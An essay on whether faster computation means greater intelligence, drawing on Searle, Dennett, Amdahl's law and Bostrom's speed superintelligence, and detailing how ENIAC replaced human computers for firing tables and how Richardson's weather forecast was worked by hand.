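# Does Faster Computation Amount to Greater Intelligence? From Vacuum-Tube Computers to Present AI

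## The claim that speed is not intelligence

Electronic computers have done arithmetic faster than people since the 1940s, but hardly anyone thinks the first ones were intelligent. Some people argue that speed has nothing to do with intelligence, so a faster computer poses no new danger. Others reply that a large enough gain in speed changes what a machine can do, and that a mind no better than a human one would be a threat if it ran thousands of times faster.

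In *Should We Worry Artificial Neurons Can Now Compute Faster Than The Human Brain?*, the statistician William Briggs (2018) used a memory from school to argue that speed is not intelligence. In 1978 a classmate brought a Texas Instruments pocket calculator to geometry class, and it found the cube root of 513,537,536,512 almost instantly. The same calculation takes at least a minute by hand, yet the calculator had no mind and did not know what a number was. Briggs also pointed to older devices that outran people at arithmetic: ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, mechanical adding machines, and the abacus, which is thousands of years old. If quick calculation made a mind, all of these devices would have one. None does, and by the same reasoning, artificial neurons that are faster than ours bring a mind no nearer and are no cause for worry.

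Briggs must have written this at the end of January or the beginning of February 2018, because he was answering "last week's" news in *Nature*. There Reardon (2018), in *Artificial neurons compute faster than the human brain*, had reported on 26 January that superconducting chips modelled on neurons process information faster and more efficiently than the brain does. The device behind the headline was more modest. Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues (2018), in *Ultralow power artificial synapses using nanotextured magnetic Josephson junctions*, had built an artificial synapse, the connection through which one brain cell acts on another. Tiny magnetic clusters sit inside it, and the more of them point the same way, the less current it takes to make the device fire. According to NIST, the US standards institute where the team worked, it can fire a billion times a second against 50 times for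 a brain cell, a ratio of 20 million. (Briggs gave a higher figure still, over 100 gigahertz.)

So the record was for the speed of a part. Nobody had a brain-like machine to run at that rate, and the parts did not yet learn by themselves. Moore explained in *Superconducting Synapse Could Let Neuromorphic Chips Beat Brain's Energy Efficiency* that learning had to happen "off-line" because one artificial neuron could not teach another without help. Briggs was right that the number on its own did not bring artificial intelligence closer, but his reason was much broader and would apply just as well to a finished machine.

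### Awareness, understanding and capability

Briggs asked whether the calculator was aware that it was computing, and then whether it understood what a number is, to settle whether anyone should worry. These are different matters, and the claim that speed is not intelligence can refer to any of them. It can mean that speed does not produce awareness, so a faster machine no more feels or experiences anything than a slow one; that speed does not produce understanding, a grasp of what the symbols stand for; or that speed does not extend capability, the set of tasks a system can complete to a given standard in the time available.

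A reader may accept the claims about awareness and understanding but reject the one about capability. For example, Briggs's own calculator understood nothing, yet it let a schoolboy find cube roots in half a minute. The abacus is a poorer example because it calculates nothing until a person moves the beads. Its speed comes from a person using a good tool and a practised method.

Briggs's deeper reason for his confidence has little to do with speed. In *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)* he holds that machines cannot apprehend universals (general ideas, as opposed to particular instances), truth and falsity, or logical connections. If he is right, no machine understands anything at any speed, and the calculator and ENIAC merely illustrate a conclusion he reached by a different argument. That argument does not lessen the worry about machines' effects on people, because those effects depend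 on what machines can do, and a machine may do a great deal without apprehending universals.

Capability can also be tested, whereas awareness and understanding are hard to observe from outside, and philosophers disagree about what would count as observing them. Testing the claim about capability requires a case in which the speed changes and the method stays the same, or nearly so. One can then check whether the machine completes tasks that were out of reach before. Historical cases include calculations that passed from people with desk calculators to ENIAC, weather forecasts worked by hand and then by machine, and chess programs moved to faster hardware. A gain in capability may also count as a gain in intelligence, defined here as the ability to solve varied and unfamiliar problems, in some of these cases and not in others.

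### The Chinese room, at any speed

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computation does not amount to understanding. He was arguing against a test that Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under which a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation. Turing meant the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was too vague to discuss.

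Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself passing such a test in a language he does not know. He sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them, which are in fact questions. He looks up the shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are in fact good answers. Those outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle understands not a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets the reasoning out in three steps:

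1. If the right program were enough for understanding, there would be a program for Chinese such that anything running it understood Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program and not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

This rests on a more general argument that programs work on the form of symbols (syntax), that minds have thoughts with meaning (semantics), and that syntax does not suffice for semantics.

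Speed appears nowhere in these premises, because Searle meant the argument to cover any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, whatever the program or machine. Suppose an answer takes a billion steps. A chip that carries out a billion steps a second replies in one second, while Searle, carrying out one step a second without sleep, needs nearly 32 years. For Searle, this difference does not matter philosophically, because the steps are the same. If carrying them out over 32 years produces no understanding, carrying them out in a second produces none either. *Minds, brains, and programs* therefore concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking".

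Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The dispute has gone on for decades and is still not settled.

Daniel Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) raised a different objection, that Searle had left out time. Dennett argued that a creature is not practically intelligent, however complex it may be, if it cannot work out what matters in its surroundings soon enough to fend for itself. He added that only relative speed counts. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing, though the slowed mind would be helpless in our universe.

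Dennett compared two machines that run the same program and compute the same function, one of them about a million times slower than the other. He imagined the slow one built from beer cans and string, an image he borrowed from Searle. A reply that takes the fast machine one second takes the slow one eleven and a half days, so only the fast machine can steer a body through the real world. For that reason, he thought we might call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one. The fast machine can take part in exchanges with its surroundings that the slow one always misses, but he did not suppose that anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. Similarly, missile-defence software that is correct in every line but runs a thousand times too slowly cannot intercept a missile.

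Dennett took the point as a reason to doubt computers, and was ready to bet that only organic brains would prove fast enough for clever behaviour in real time. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain carries out some 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He granted that this forecast about hardware was speculative, and the argument about time does not depend on it.

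Searle was not persuaded. In an exchange of letters with Dennett that The New York Review of Books printed after Searle's November 1995 review, he objected that Dennett "presupposes a kind of behaviorism", the assumption that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them. He said the Chinese room puts exactly this assumption in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin also disagreed with Dennett about speed, arguing that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thought or consciousness. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

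The psychologist Steven Pinker took a middle course. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves that oscillate far too slowly to see, but it would be a mistake to infer from the darkness that light is not an electromagnetic wave. Pinker argues that Searle has similarly slowed a computation down until nobody would call it understanding. This weakens the intuition on which the Chinese room relies, but it does not show that the fast version understands.

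On understanding, Searle and Maudlin seem to have the better of Dennett, since it is hard to see how changing only the speed of a process could give it understanding or take it away. But Searle assumes that the program in the Chinese room gives the right answers, and asks what is still missing. Someone who fears what machines will do can therefore accept his whole argument and be no less afraid. Dennett's point does hold for what machines can do, because when a task has a deadline, speed is part of a system's ability to do it, whether or not we call the system a mind. He has not shown that speed is enough, though, since both of his machines run a program that was already good.

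### Speed, throughput and Amdahl's law

People commonly use "speed" to mean two different quantities. Strictly, speed is the number of steps a machine carries out one after another in a given time. Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given time, and adding machines that work side by side can raise it without raising speed. The brain is slow but has high throughput. Its cells fire some tens of times a second, but a vast number of them work at once; Dennett put the number of channels in the millions, if not billions. NIST's ratio of 20 million compares one synapse with one brain cell, so it can't be used to predict which whole system would finish a task first.

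Throughput cannot always replace speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. Parallel work helps when a job splits into parts that can be done independently, and even then the workers lose time telling each other what they have found.

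Most jobs contain some part that does not get faster. Engineers work out the consequence with Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. Let the whole job take one unit of time at first. Somebody speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor *s*. The untouched share still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*, so the job as a whole becomes faster by the factor

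1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 90% of a job runs ten times faster, the whole job runs about 5.3 times faster. If that part runs a thousand times faster, the whole job runs about 9.9 times faster. As that part gets faster still, the overall gain approaches ten but never reaches it, because the remaining tenth of the job takes as long as before. The rule applies to any process with a slow part, including a very fast mind that has to wait for an experiment to finish or for a person to reply.

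### Method, and what any computer can compute

A machine's method is the program, model or procedure it runs. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast*, an article by a sceptic about machine intelligence, uses a small example to distinguish method from speed. Two computers have to solve *x* + 2 = 5 by trying numbers. One is the fastest supercomputer in the world, but its program tries only negative numbers. The other is a pocket calculator that starts at zero and counts up. The calculator succeeds on its fourth attempt, while the supercomputer never succeeds because its speed only lets it try wrong numbers faster.

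The example is sound so far, but it depends partly on the choice of equation. If the equation were *x* + 2 = 1,000,000,002 and both machines counted up from zero, a calculator making ten attempts a second would need more than three years, while a machine making a billion a second would need about one second. Both machines now use the same method, so whether anyone gets an answer in time depends only on speed.

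The sceptic's article also makes a stronger claim, that faster computers can never reach human intelligence, and bases it on the halting problem. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. A theorem establishes that no computer, however fast, can do this in every case. But the article then claims that general solutions to playing games, recognising images and understanding language face the same barrier. People do these things without a general solution to the halting problem, and a machine would not need one to match them.

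In 1936 Turing described a machine that can imitate any other computing machine by treating that machine's rules as data. The universal machine looks up what the other would do in its present state, does it, records the new state and looks up the next rule. It may need dozens of its own steps to imitate one step of the other machine, but it can reproduce every step. An ordinary computer can do the same if it has enough memory and time. So can a patient person with paper and a rule book. Turing wrote a chess program for just such a "paper machine", and the person working it need not have known that the game was chess. Dennett mentions that John von Neumann showed that even a flat, two-dimensional machine can be universal, though it is slower because its wires cannot cross and its signals have to take turns, like cars at a junction.

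A slower computer could therefore eventually compute anything that a faster one can, and people with pencils could in principle have solved any problem that ENIAC could. Speed changes which answers arrive in time to be useful, and the size of that change depends on the method. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, a machine that becomes a thousand times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger in the same time. If the method is exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, and each further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities, the same speedup allows only about ten more choices, since ten doublings multiply the possibilities by 1,024.

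### Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the distinction between speed and method to minds. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a speed superintelligence as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. It could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot.

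*Superintelligence 5* also repeats Bostrom's hardware figures, which put digital components at ten million times the speed of neurons and signals between them at about two million times faster. These are again speeds of parts. A mind that thinks ten million times faster would also need a program that does what a human mind does, and enough hardware to run it without long waits. The definition of a speed superintelligence assumes that someone has already worked out how to make such a program.

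Bostrom thought that each of the two kinds would be better at some tasks when it first appeared, but that either could eventually create the other, so both could do the same tasks in the long run. A commenter on Briggs's post made a similar but cruder argument. He wrote that speed would certainly help if people tried to evolve intelligence by genetic programming, in which a computer varies programs at random and keeps those that do best. A faster machine can run more generations in a year, and may find a method that nobody had before.

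## ENIAC against human computers

The US Army paid for ENIAC because people could not do its artillery calculations fast enough. ENIAC did the same job, and several writers recorded how long people and the machine took. The switch is therefore an early test of what speed adds when the method stays nearly the same.

### Firing tables and the people who computed them

Until the 1940s a computer was a person, and the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland employed computers to calculate firing tables. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* describes a firing table as a small booklet attached to a gun, from which soldiers read the right firing angle for a given distance. The angle also depended on wind, temperature and the type of ground under the gun. The National Museum of the United States Army adds humidity, air density and muzzle velocity,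 the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel. Because of these variables, each table required many trajectories. A biographical article, *Herman Goldstine*, puts the number at about 3,000, each requiring about 750 calculations.

No simple formula gives the path of a shell, because air resistance depends on the shell's speed, and the speed changes all the time. The computers followed the flight in short steps instead. Let *x* be the distance travelled and *y* the height, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be the velocities in those two directions. The horizontal acceleration is then −*Fx*′ and the vertical acceleration is −*Fy*′ − *g*, where *g* is gravity and *F* is the drag,

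*F* = *G*(*v*) × *H*(*y*) / *C*.

*G* is the air resistance at speed *v*, *H* allows for the thinner air higher up, and *C* depends on the form of the projectile. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, reproduces instructions from a manual of 1921 that turn these equations into clerical work. For each moment of the flight the computer had to:

1. take the two velocities from the trajectory sheet, look up their squares and add them, which gives the square of the shell's speed;
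2. look up *G* for that speed in one table and *H* for the present height in another;
3. combine *G*, *H* and *C* to get the drag;
4. multiply the drag by each velocity to get the accelerations, and from these work out the velocities and position at the next moment.

The manual even used logarithms to turn the multiplications into additions. A worker could follow it without knowing any ballistics. Turing described this kind of worker in 1950, when he wrote that a human computer follows fixed rules and has no authority to deviate from them in any detail.

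The human computers could do much more than the job required. Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* collects the memories of some of them. By 1943 nearly all were women. The laboratory first hired mathematics graduates, then, when those ran out, trained women who had only high-school mathematics. Kathleen McNulty, who had a mathematics degree, did not know what numerical integration meant when she arrived in 1942. The textbook was not much help, and she learned the method only when somebody took her through it step by step with a calculator and a huge sheet of columned paper. At one point about 100 women worked in two shifts in Philadelphia, six days a week. Each shift continued the trajectories that the last had left unfinished, which any of the women could do because the sheets recorded everything they needed.

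The laboratory also used a differential analyzer, a machine that represented quantities by continuous movement instead of digits. Bullynck puts it at about fifty times the speed of a human computer, excluding setup time, but its results were less accurate. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) reports that one of its amplifiers frequently failed towards the end of a long trajectory calculation, and the operators lost all the work up to then.

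### Switching without moving parts

Digital machines before ENIAC calculated with relays, switches in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. Because the contact had to move, even a fast, reliable relay took five to ten milliseconds to operate. In a vacuum tube, a voltage on a wire grid passes or blocks a current of electrons, with no moving parts. A tube did the equivalent job in half a microsecond to one microsecond. *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) reports that tubes cost about as much as relays and worked about 10,000 times faster. Weik counted some 19,000 tubes in the finished machine. ENIAC used mechanical parts only to read and punch the cards that carried its input and output.

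ENIAC stored each decimal digit in a ring of ten flip-flops. A flip-flop is a pair of tubes, only one of which conducts at a time, so it has two states. One flip-flop in the ring was always in a different state from the other nine, and its position represented the digit. Each incoming pulse moved that position forward by one. Ten rings and a counter for the plus or minus sign made up an accumulator, which could hold a ten-digit number and add another to it. A central unit sent out a pulse every 10 microseconds, and one addition cycle took twenty pulses, or 200 microseconds.

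Addition was therefore a kind of counting. Suppose one accumulator holds 38 and a second sends it 27. Seven pulses travel down the units wire while two travel down the tens wire. The units ring moves on seven places, from 8 through 9 and 0 to 5, and sends a carry pulse to the tens ring as it passes 9. The tens ring moves from 3 to 6, two places for the pulses it received and one for the carry. The first accumulator now holds 65. Adding two ten-digit numbers took no longer, because every digit had its own wire and ring.

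For multiplication ENIAC had a separate unit with the multiplication table, up to nine times nine, built into its circuits. To multiply 47 by 36, it first took the 6. Six sevens are 42 and six fours are 24. The unit kept the left-hand and right-hand digits of these products apart, which gave 240 from the left-hand digits and 42 from the right-hand ones. Next it took the 3, which stands for thirty. The products 21 and 12 gave 1,200 and 210. One accumulator now held 240 + 1,200 = 1,440 and another held 42 + 210 = 252, and adding the two gave 1,692. Each digit of the multiplier took one addition cycle. Weik gives 2.6 milliseconds for two ten-digit numbers, which is thirteen cycles, ten for the digits and three for everything else. (The designers' own figure of 360 multiplications a second works out slightly slower.)

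Weik remarked that ENIAC's multiplier worked much as a human would. Most of the machine also worked this way, using steps that a schoolchild could have done with a pencil.

### Twenty hours against thirty seconds

Later writers usually repeat a comparison from Weik. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, the differential analyzer needed 15 minutes, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. ENIAC was therefore about 2,400 times as fast as the person and 30 times as fast as the analyzer.

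Other sources give different times for the work by hand. The University of Pennsylvania gives 12 hours, which would make the ratio 1,440. That figure may refer to a shorter flight, or to one calculated in coarser steps, since the time by hand grows with the number of steps. *Herman Goldstine* gives 12 days for one trajectory and more than four years for a table. The 12 days must be a slip for 12 hours, because 3,000 trajectories at 12 hours each come to 36,000 hours, or just over four years of nonstop work. APS News' *August 1946* (2002) gives up to 40 hours by hand and about 30 minutes for the analyzer, then repeats Weik's figures a paragraph later. In both pairs of figures the person takes 80 times as long as the analyzer, so the 40 hours probably refer to a trajectory that took twice as much work and should not be compared with ENIAC's 30 seconds.

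The ratio is far larger for single operations than for a whole trajectory. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, uses as its standard a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. ENIAC added 35,000 times as fast and multiplied about 31,000 times as fast, with longer numbers. A desk calculator narrows the gap for multiplication. Slides from a course by the mathematician Richard Hamming, *History of Computers* (2006), list a speed of one operation every 20 seconds for hand calculators. ENIAC could multiply about 7,700 times in that time, which is still three times the ratio for a whole trajectory.

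Most of the difference arose because ENIAC did more arithmetic for each trajectory than a person did. At 2.6 milliseconds each, a person's 750 calculations would have taken ENIAC about two seconds. If those calculations had been enough, the ratio for the trajectory would have been around 36,000, close to the figures for addition and multiplication by hand. But ENIAC could not easily copy the person's procedure. People saved labour by taking large steps with a fairly complicated formula, whereas ENIAC had very little storage and took half a second to read each card. According to Bullynck, its designers therefore chose a simpler formula, Heun's method, and much smaller steps. Heun's method calculates the acceleration at the start of a step, uses it to estimate where the shell will be at the end, calculates the acceleration there, and averages the two. The error in one step shrinks with the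 cube of the step's length, so a step a tenth as long has a thousandth of the error. Since the flight then takes ten times as many steps, the total error becomes about a hundred times smaller.

ENIAC's small steps let rounding errors build up over a long run, because each step rounded its results. The army's tables of air resistance were also rough, which had not mattered much to people who took large steps. The mathematician Isaac Schoenberg had to find ways to smooth the tables before ENIAC could use them safely, and this work later grew into the theory of splines, curves built from pieces that join smoothly.

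ENIAC and the human computers solved the same equations step by step but used different formulas, partly because the machine was faster. The designers expected this change. Eckert and colleagues wrote in 1945 that existing techniques aimed to keep the number of operations low, and that this might no longer matter. A person could still follow the new procedure. Two of the first programmers, Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman, worked out a test trajectory by hand exactly as ENIAC would, so that they could check the machine's steps against theirs. Preparing a whole table that way would have been impractical.

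The army could have achieved some of the same gain by hiring more human computers. Eckert and colleagues put the laboratory's staff at about 200. If each took 20 hours to compute a trajectory, together they finished ten an hour. ENIAC could finish 120, so the army would have needed 2,400 people to match it. But even 2,400 people would have taken 20 hours to produce the first result, because each step of a trajectory depends on the result of the step before. This delay mattered little for firing tables, since each table needs thousands of separate trajectories. It matters a great deal to someone who has to see one answer before choosing the next question. Eckert and colleagues thought that getting answers quickly enough to work this way would be one of the main benefits of a fast machine, because a physicist or engineer could use it like the other equipment in his laboratory.

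### What speed did not fix

ENIAC came too late for the wartime tables. The army signed the contract in June 1943, and the machine did its first real work, a calculation for the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, in the autumn of 1945, after the war ended. Faster arithmetic also left other limits in place.

The first limit on ENIAC's speed was storage. ENIAC held at most twenty ten-digit numbers, so larger calculations required punching intermediate results on cards and reading them in again later. In an example that Eckert and colleagues worked through, calculating the airflow around a pointed supersonic projectile needed about 90 multiplications at each of about a thousand points. ENIAC could do the arithmetic in about five minutes, but punching the 2,000 cards, at 100 a minute, took twenty. Even with an infinitely fast multiplier, the job would still have taken twenty minutes, as Amdahl's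 law implies. Similarly, although a tube switched about 10,000 times as fast as a relay, the designers estimated that ENIAC as a whole was only about 100 times as fast as a relay computer.

The second limit was preparation. Operators originally programmed ENIAC by setting switches and plugging cables between its units, and they had to do this again for each new problem. Weik reports weeks of checking and set-up. An army training text, *Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer*, gives four hours to two days, and Eckert and colleagues mention several hours. The shorter times probably cover only the plugging, and the weeks include planning the program and finding its mistakes. For a new problem, a human computer needed a new sheet of instructions and perhaps a new table.

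Suppose ENIAC takes 80 hours to set up. A person who starts calculating when the set-up begins finishes a trajectory every 20 hours, and so has finished four by the time ENIAC starts. ENIAC matches that total in two minutes and is ahead from then on. A staff of 200 would keep its lead much longer.

| Trajectories needed | One person | 200 people | ENIAC, with 80 hours of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
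| 1 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 4 | 80 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 5 | 100 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 1,000 | 20,000 hours | 100 hours | 88 hours |
| 3,000 (one firing table) | 60,000 hours | 300 hours | 105 hours |

On these assumptions, ENIAC overtakes the 200 people at about 870 trajectories, less than a third of the way through one table. It is about 570 times as fast as one person for a whole table, but takes four times as long as one person for a single trajectory. ENIAC suited firing tables because the same program could run for days. It would have been a poor choice for small problems that changed every day.

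Speed also did not make the program correct. Two of the programmers, Betty Snyder and Jean Jennings, prepared the trajectory that ENIAC was to compute at its public demonstration in February 1946. As Jennings told Fritz, the program ran perfectly the night before, except that it kept computing the shell's flight through the earth after the shell reached the ground. The two women checked everything until about two in the morning and gave up. During the night Snyder realised what was wrong, and in the morning she fixed it by flipping one switch. A person filling in the columns by hand would surely have noticed the height turn negative, but ENIAC tested only for the conditions its programmers had set.

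### Instructions as fast as the arithmetic

A computer needs an instruction for each operation, and a relay machine could read its instructions from paper tape without losing much speed. The Bell Model V, a relay computer that the army also had at Aberdeen, took 0.3 seconds to add and one second to multiply, and according to Bullynck it read about one instruction every two seconds. ENIAC added in 200 microseconds. If it had read each instruction from a card, at half a second per card, it would have spent 2,500 times as long waiting as adding and run at about the pace of a relay machine.

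ENIAC's designers used cables to control the sequence of operations because tape, though quick to change, was slow to read. When one unit finished its operation, it sent a pulse along a cable that started the next, so instructions took effect at electronic speed. But setting up the cables for a new program took a long time. An electronic machine needed instructions that were quick both to read and to change, and it could have them if it kept them in the same fast memory as its numbers. Loading a new program would then be like loading new data.

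That required much more memory than ENIAC's, which held twenty numbers. Early in 1944 Eckert and Mauchly invented a device that made a hundredfold increase practical, and the team began to plan a second machine, EDVAC. The mathematician John von Neumann set out its design in a draft report of June 1945. Eckert and colleagues expected EDVAC to multiply about three times as fast as ENIAC, in about one millisecond instead of three. They calculated that it would solve the airflow problem about fifteen times as fast, in two minutes instead of half an hour, mainly because it would have room to keep the intermediate results in fast memory.

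In April 1948, before EDVAC was ready, the physicist Nick Metropolis completed a conversion of ENIAC. According to Haigh, Priestley and Rope in *Engineering the Miracle of the ENIAC*, this made it the first computer to run programs written in the style of von Neumann's draft. Instead of moving cables, programmers now set coded instructions on banks of switches that had originally held tables of numbers, and ENIAC carried them out one after another. The conversion slowed ENIAC down, because it had previously been able to do several operations at once. Its users accepted this because they had more speed than they could use and could now switch between problems much more quickly.

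### Hamming and Turing

Time's *Eniac*, a report on the 1946 demonstration, called the machine the latest and greatest mechanical brain. People who worked with such machines claimed less for them. A 1949 report on the computers at Aberdeen, which Bullynck quotes, states that the machine does not solve a problem, because a person has to devise the method and the sequence of operations. ENIAC had practically no intelligence in the sense used here, while the women whose work it took over had a good deal. Six of them learned to program it, mostly from block diagrams and conversations with the engineers, before full manuals existed.

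In *Digital Filters*, a lecture for engineers, Hamming (1995) recalled often hearing in the early days that a computer was just a bigger, faster desk calculator, and that people could do the same work with pencil and paper. He answered that this view ignored the machines' speed, accuracy, reliability and lower cost. He said that a change of a single order of magnitude typically produces fundamentally new effects, and that computers were many orders of magnitude faster than people. He added that those who saw no essential difference never contributed anything significant to the development of computers.

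That last remark proves little, since people who think a machine is uninteresting will rarely spend their careers on it. Hamming also grouped speed with three other advantages, so his reply does not show what speed does alone. The rule is a generalisation from experience, and the firing tables do not fit it very well. The differential analyzer was 80 times as fast as a person, nearly two orders of magnitude, but it gave the army more trajectories of the same kind, calculated less accurately.

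The airflow problem is a better example. A full set of answers meant solving it about 250 times. Eckert and colleagues estimated that this would take 125 hours on ENIAC and about 8,000 hours on a relay computer, which is close to a year of running day and night. They wrote that nobody would choose to spend that long, and that the laboratory would use a wind tunnel or a firing range instead. Both machines follow the same method, so a 64-fold gain in speed is enough to make the calculation practical, which counts as a gain in capability in the terms used here. These figures are the designers' own forecasts, made while they were seeking support for such machines, and they assume that ENIAC would run without faults. In its first years at Aberdeen, it was out of order for long periods. The people who annoyed Hamming were right that a person could in principle do every step, but they overlooked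 the limit on how many steps a person would agree to do.

Turing seemed to take the opposite view in 1950. He thought computers probably did not need to be any faster to pass as human in written conversation. Their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, and he expected this margin to cover any speed lost elsewhere. They would need more storage, but he thought engineers could supply it. He saw writing the program as the main problem. He estimated that it might take up a billion binary digits, and that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if they never had to discard any work.

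Hamming and Turing were writing about different kinds of task. Hamming meant calculations for which people already had a method, such as tracing the path of a shell or the flow of air in small steps, so speed determined how much of the work they could finish. Nobody had a method for the task Turing had in mind, and a faster machine with no program for conversation is no better at conversation. Turing still thought speed mattered. Earlier in the same paper, he wrote that one digital computer can do the work of any other "considerations of speed apart", and he listed sufficient speed, storage and a suitable program among the things a machine would need to play his game.

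Turing was probably wrong about how much speed was enough. His margin of a thousand came from comparing single parts, but the computers of 1950, unlike the brain, did their operations more or less one at a time. Dennett later cited an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain, which is 200 billion times ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second. Turing's main point still holds, because in 1950 nobody could have written the program for a faster machine either.

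Turing wanted a quicker way to produce a program for the imitation game than having sixty people spend fifty years writing it. He suggested that experimenters try a series of simple programs that could learn as a child does, and keep the ones that learned well. As with genetic programming, a faster machine can speed up this search, at least the parts that do not depend on a human teacher. Speed had already affected the choice of method in a small way with ENIAC, when its designers adopted a formula that took too many steps for people to compute a whole table with it.

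## Weather forecasts by hand and by ENIAC

Weather forecasting requires a minimum speed that ballistics did not, because the calculation must finish before the weather it predicts arrives. The army could use a firing table whenever it was ready, since a shell would fly the same way next month. A calculation that takes *c* hours to predict the weather *T* hours ahead leaves *T* − *c* hours of warning. If *c* is at least *T*, it leaves none, even if every figure is correct.

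### Richardson's six-hour forecast

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to try to calculate the weather from the full equations of the atmosphere. He worked with a slide rule during the First World War, while serving with an ambulance unit in France. His working copy disappeared during a battle in April 1917 and turned up months later under a heap of coal. He published the result in 1922 in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*.

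Forecasters at the time searched an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the present map, and expected the weather to develop as it had before. Richardson objected that astronomers do not wait for the sky to repeat itself. He divided the atmosphere into 12,000 columns, each 200 km from north to south and three degrees of longitude wide, and divided each column into five layers. He described the air in each layer of a column with seven numbers, which were its pressure, temperature, density, water content and speed in three directions. Seven equations gave the rates at which these numbers were changing. Multiplying each rate by a length of time gave the change over that time, and repeating the process would give a forecast of any length. Richardson calculated a single six-hour change for two columns in central Europe. He used observations from 20 May 1910, so he already knew what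 the weather had done.

He wrote that this took him "the best part of six weeks". The meteorologist Peter Lynch (2006), in a chapter also called *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, thinks it must have taken much longer, probably about two years at ten hours a week. Richardson estimated that practised human computers might work ten times as fast as he had, and that 32 of them could just keep pace with the weather in two columns, completing a three-hour step in three hours. At Richardson's own speed, the same work would have taken 960 hours, or 40 days without sleep.

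Richardson thought 64,000 human computers would be enough for the whole globe. He imagined them in one enormous hall, where a director shone a rosy light on regions running ahead and a blue light on those falling behind. The regions had to keep pace with each other because each column's next step depends on the latest figures from the columns around it. Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, calls 64,000 a serious underestimate and puts the figure at about a million. Richardson called it a dream that people might one day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances".

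His forecast was also wrong. It predicted that surface pressure, which is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level, would rise by 145 hPa in six hours. The measured pressure changed by less than 1 hPa. Napier Shaw, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, wrote that the wildest guess would not have been further off.

### Why the pressure came out wrong

Richardson blamed his forecast's failure on errors in the wind data, which was closer to the truth than a popular explanation, numerical instability. In numerical instability, errors grow from one step to the next because the steps are too long. Richardson's step was too long, but as American Scientist points out, he took only one, so the errors could not grow.

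Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, shows how sensitive pressure is to small differences in wind, using a box of air 15 km across. If the wind enters on the west side one metre per second faster than it leaves on the east, the box gains a 15,000th of its air every second, and at that rate the pressure doubles in about four hours. Across a 200 km column, the same difference adds about 108 hPa in six hours. An error of less than one and a half metres per second in the average winds could therefore account for Richardson's whole result. Max Margules had shown in 1904 that nobody could measure winds precisely enough to forecast in this way, and he concluded that weather forecasting was immoral and damaging to a meteorologist's character.

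Real air does not keep piling up like this, because a surplus raises the pressure, which pushes air out again. The pressure swings up and down in what meteorologists call gravity waves. These travel much faster than weather systems, and they are normally small because winds and pressures in the atmosphere are close to balance. Richardson's starting data were out of balance and so contained large gravity waves. He calculated how fast the pressure would be rising at that instant and assumed that it would keep rising at that rate for six hours. Lynch compares this to standing on a beach while a wave lifts the water by a metre in a second, and predicting that the sea will be some 20 km higher in six hours.

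Lynch tested this explanation by programming Richardson's method on a computer. With Richardson's data, the program took less time to reach nearly the same wrong answer, a rise of 145.4 hPa against 145.1 by hand. Lynch then used a digital filter to remove the rapid oscillations from the starting data, a step forecasters call initialisation, and the program forecast a realistic fall of 0.9 hPa. Richardson had come close to this solution himself. He called his forecast "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution", and his book has a three-page chapter on ways to smooth the data.

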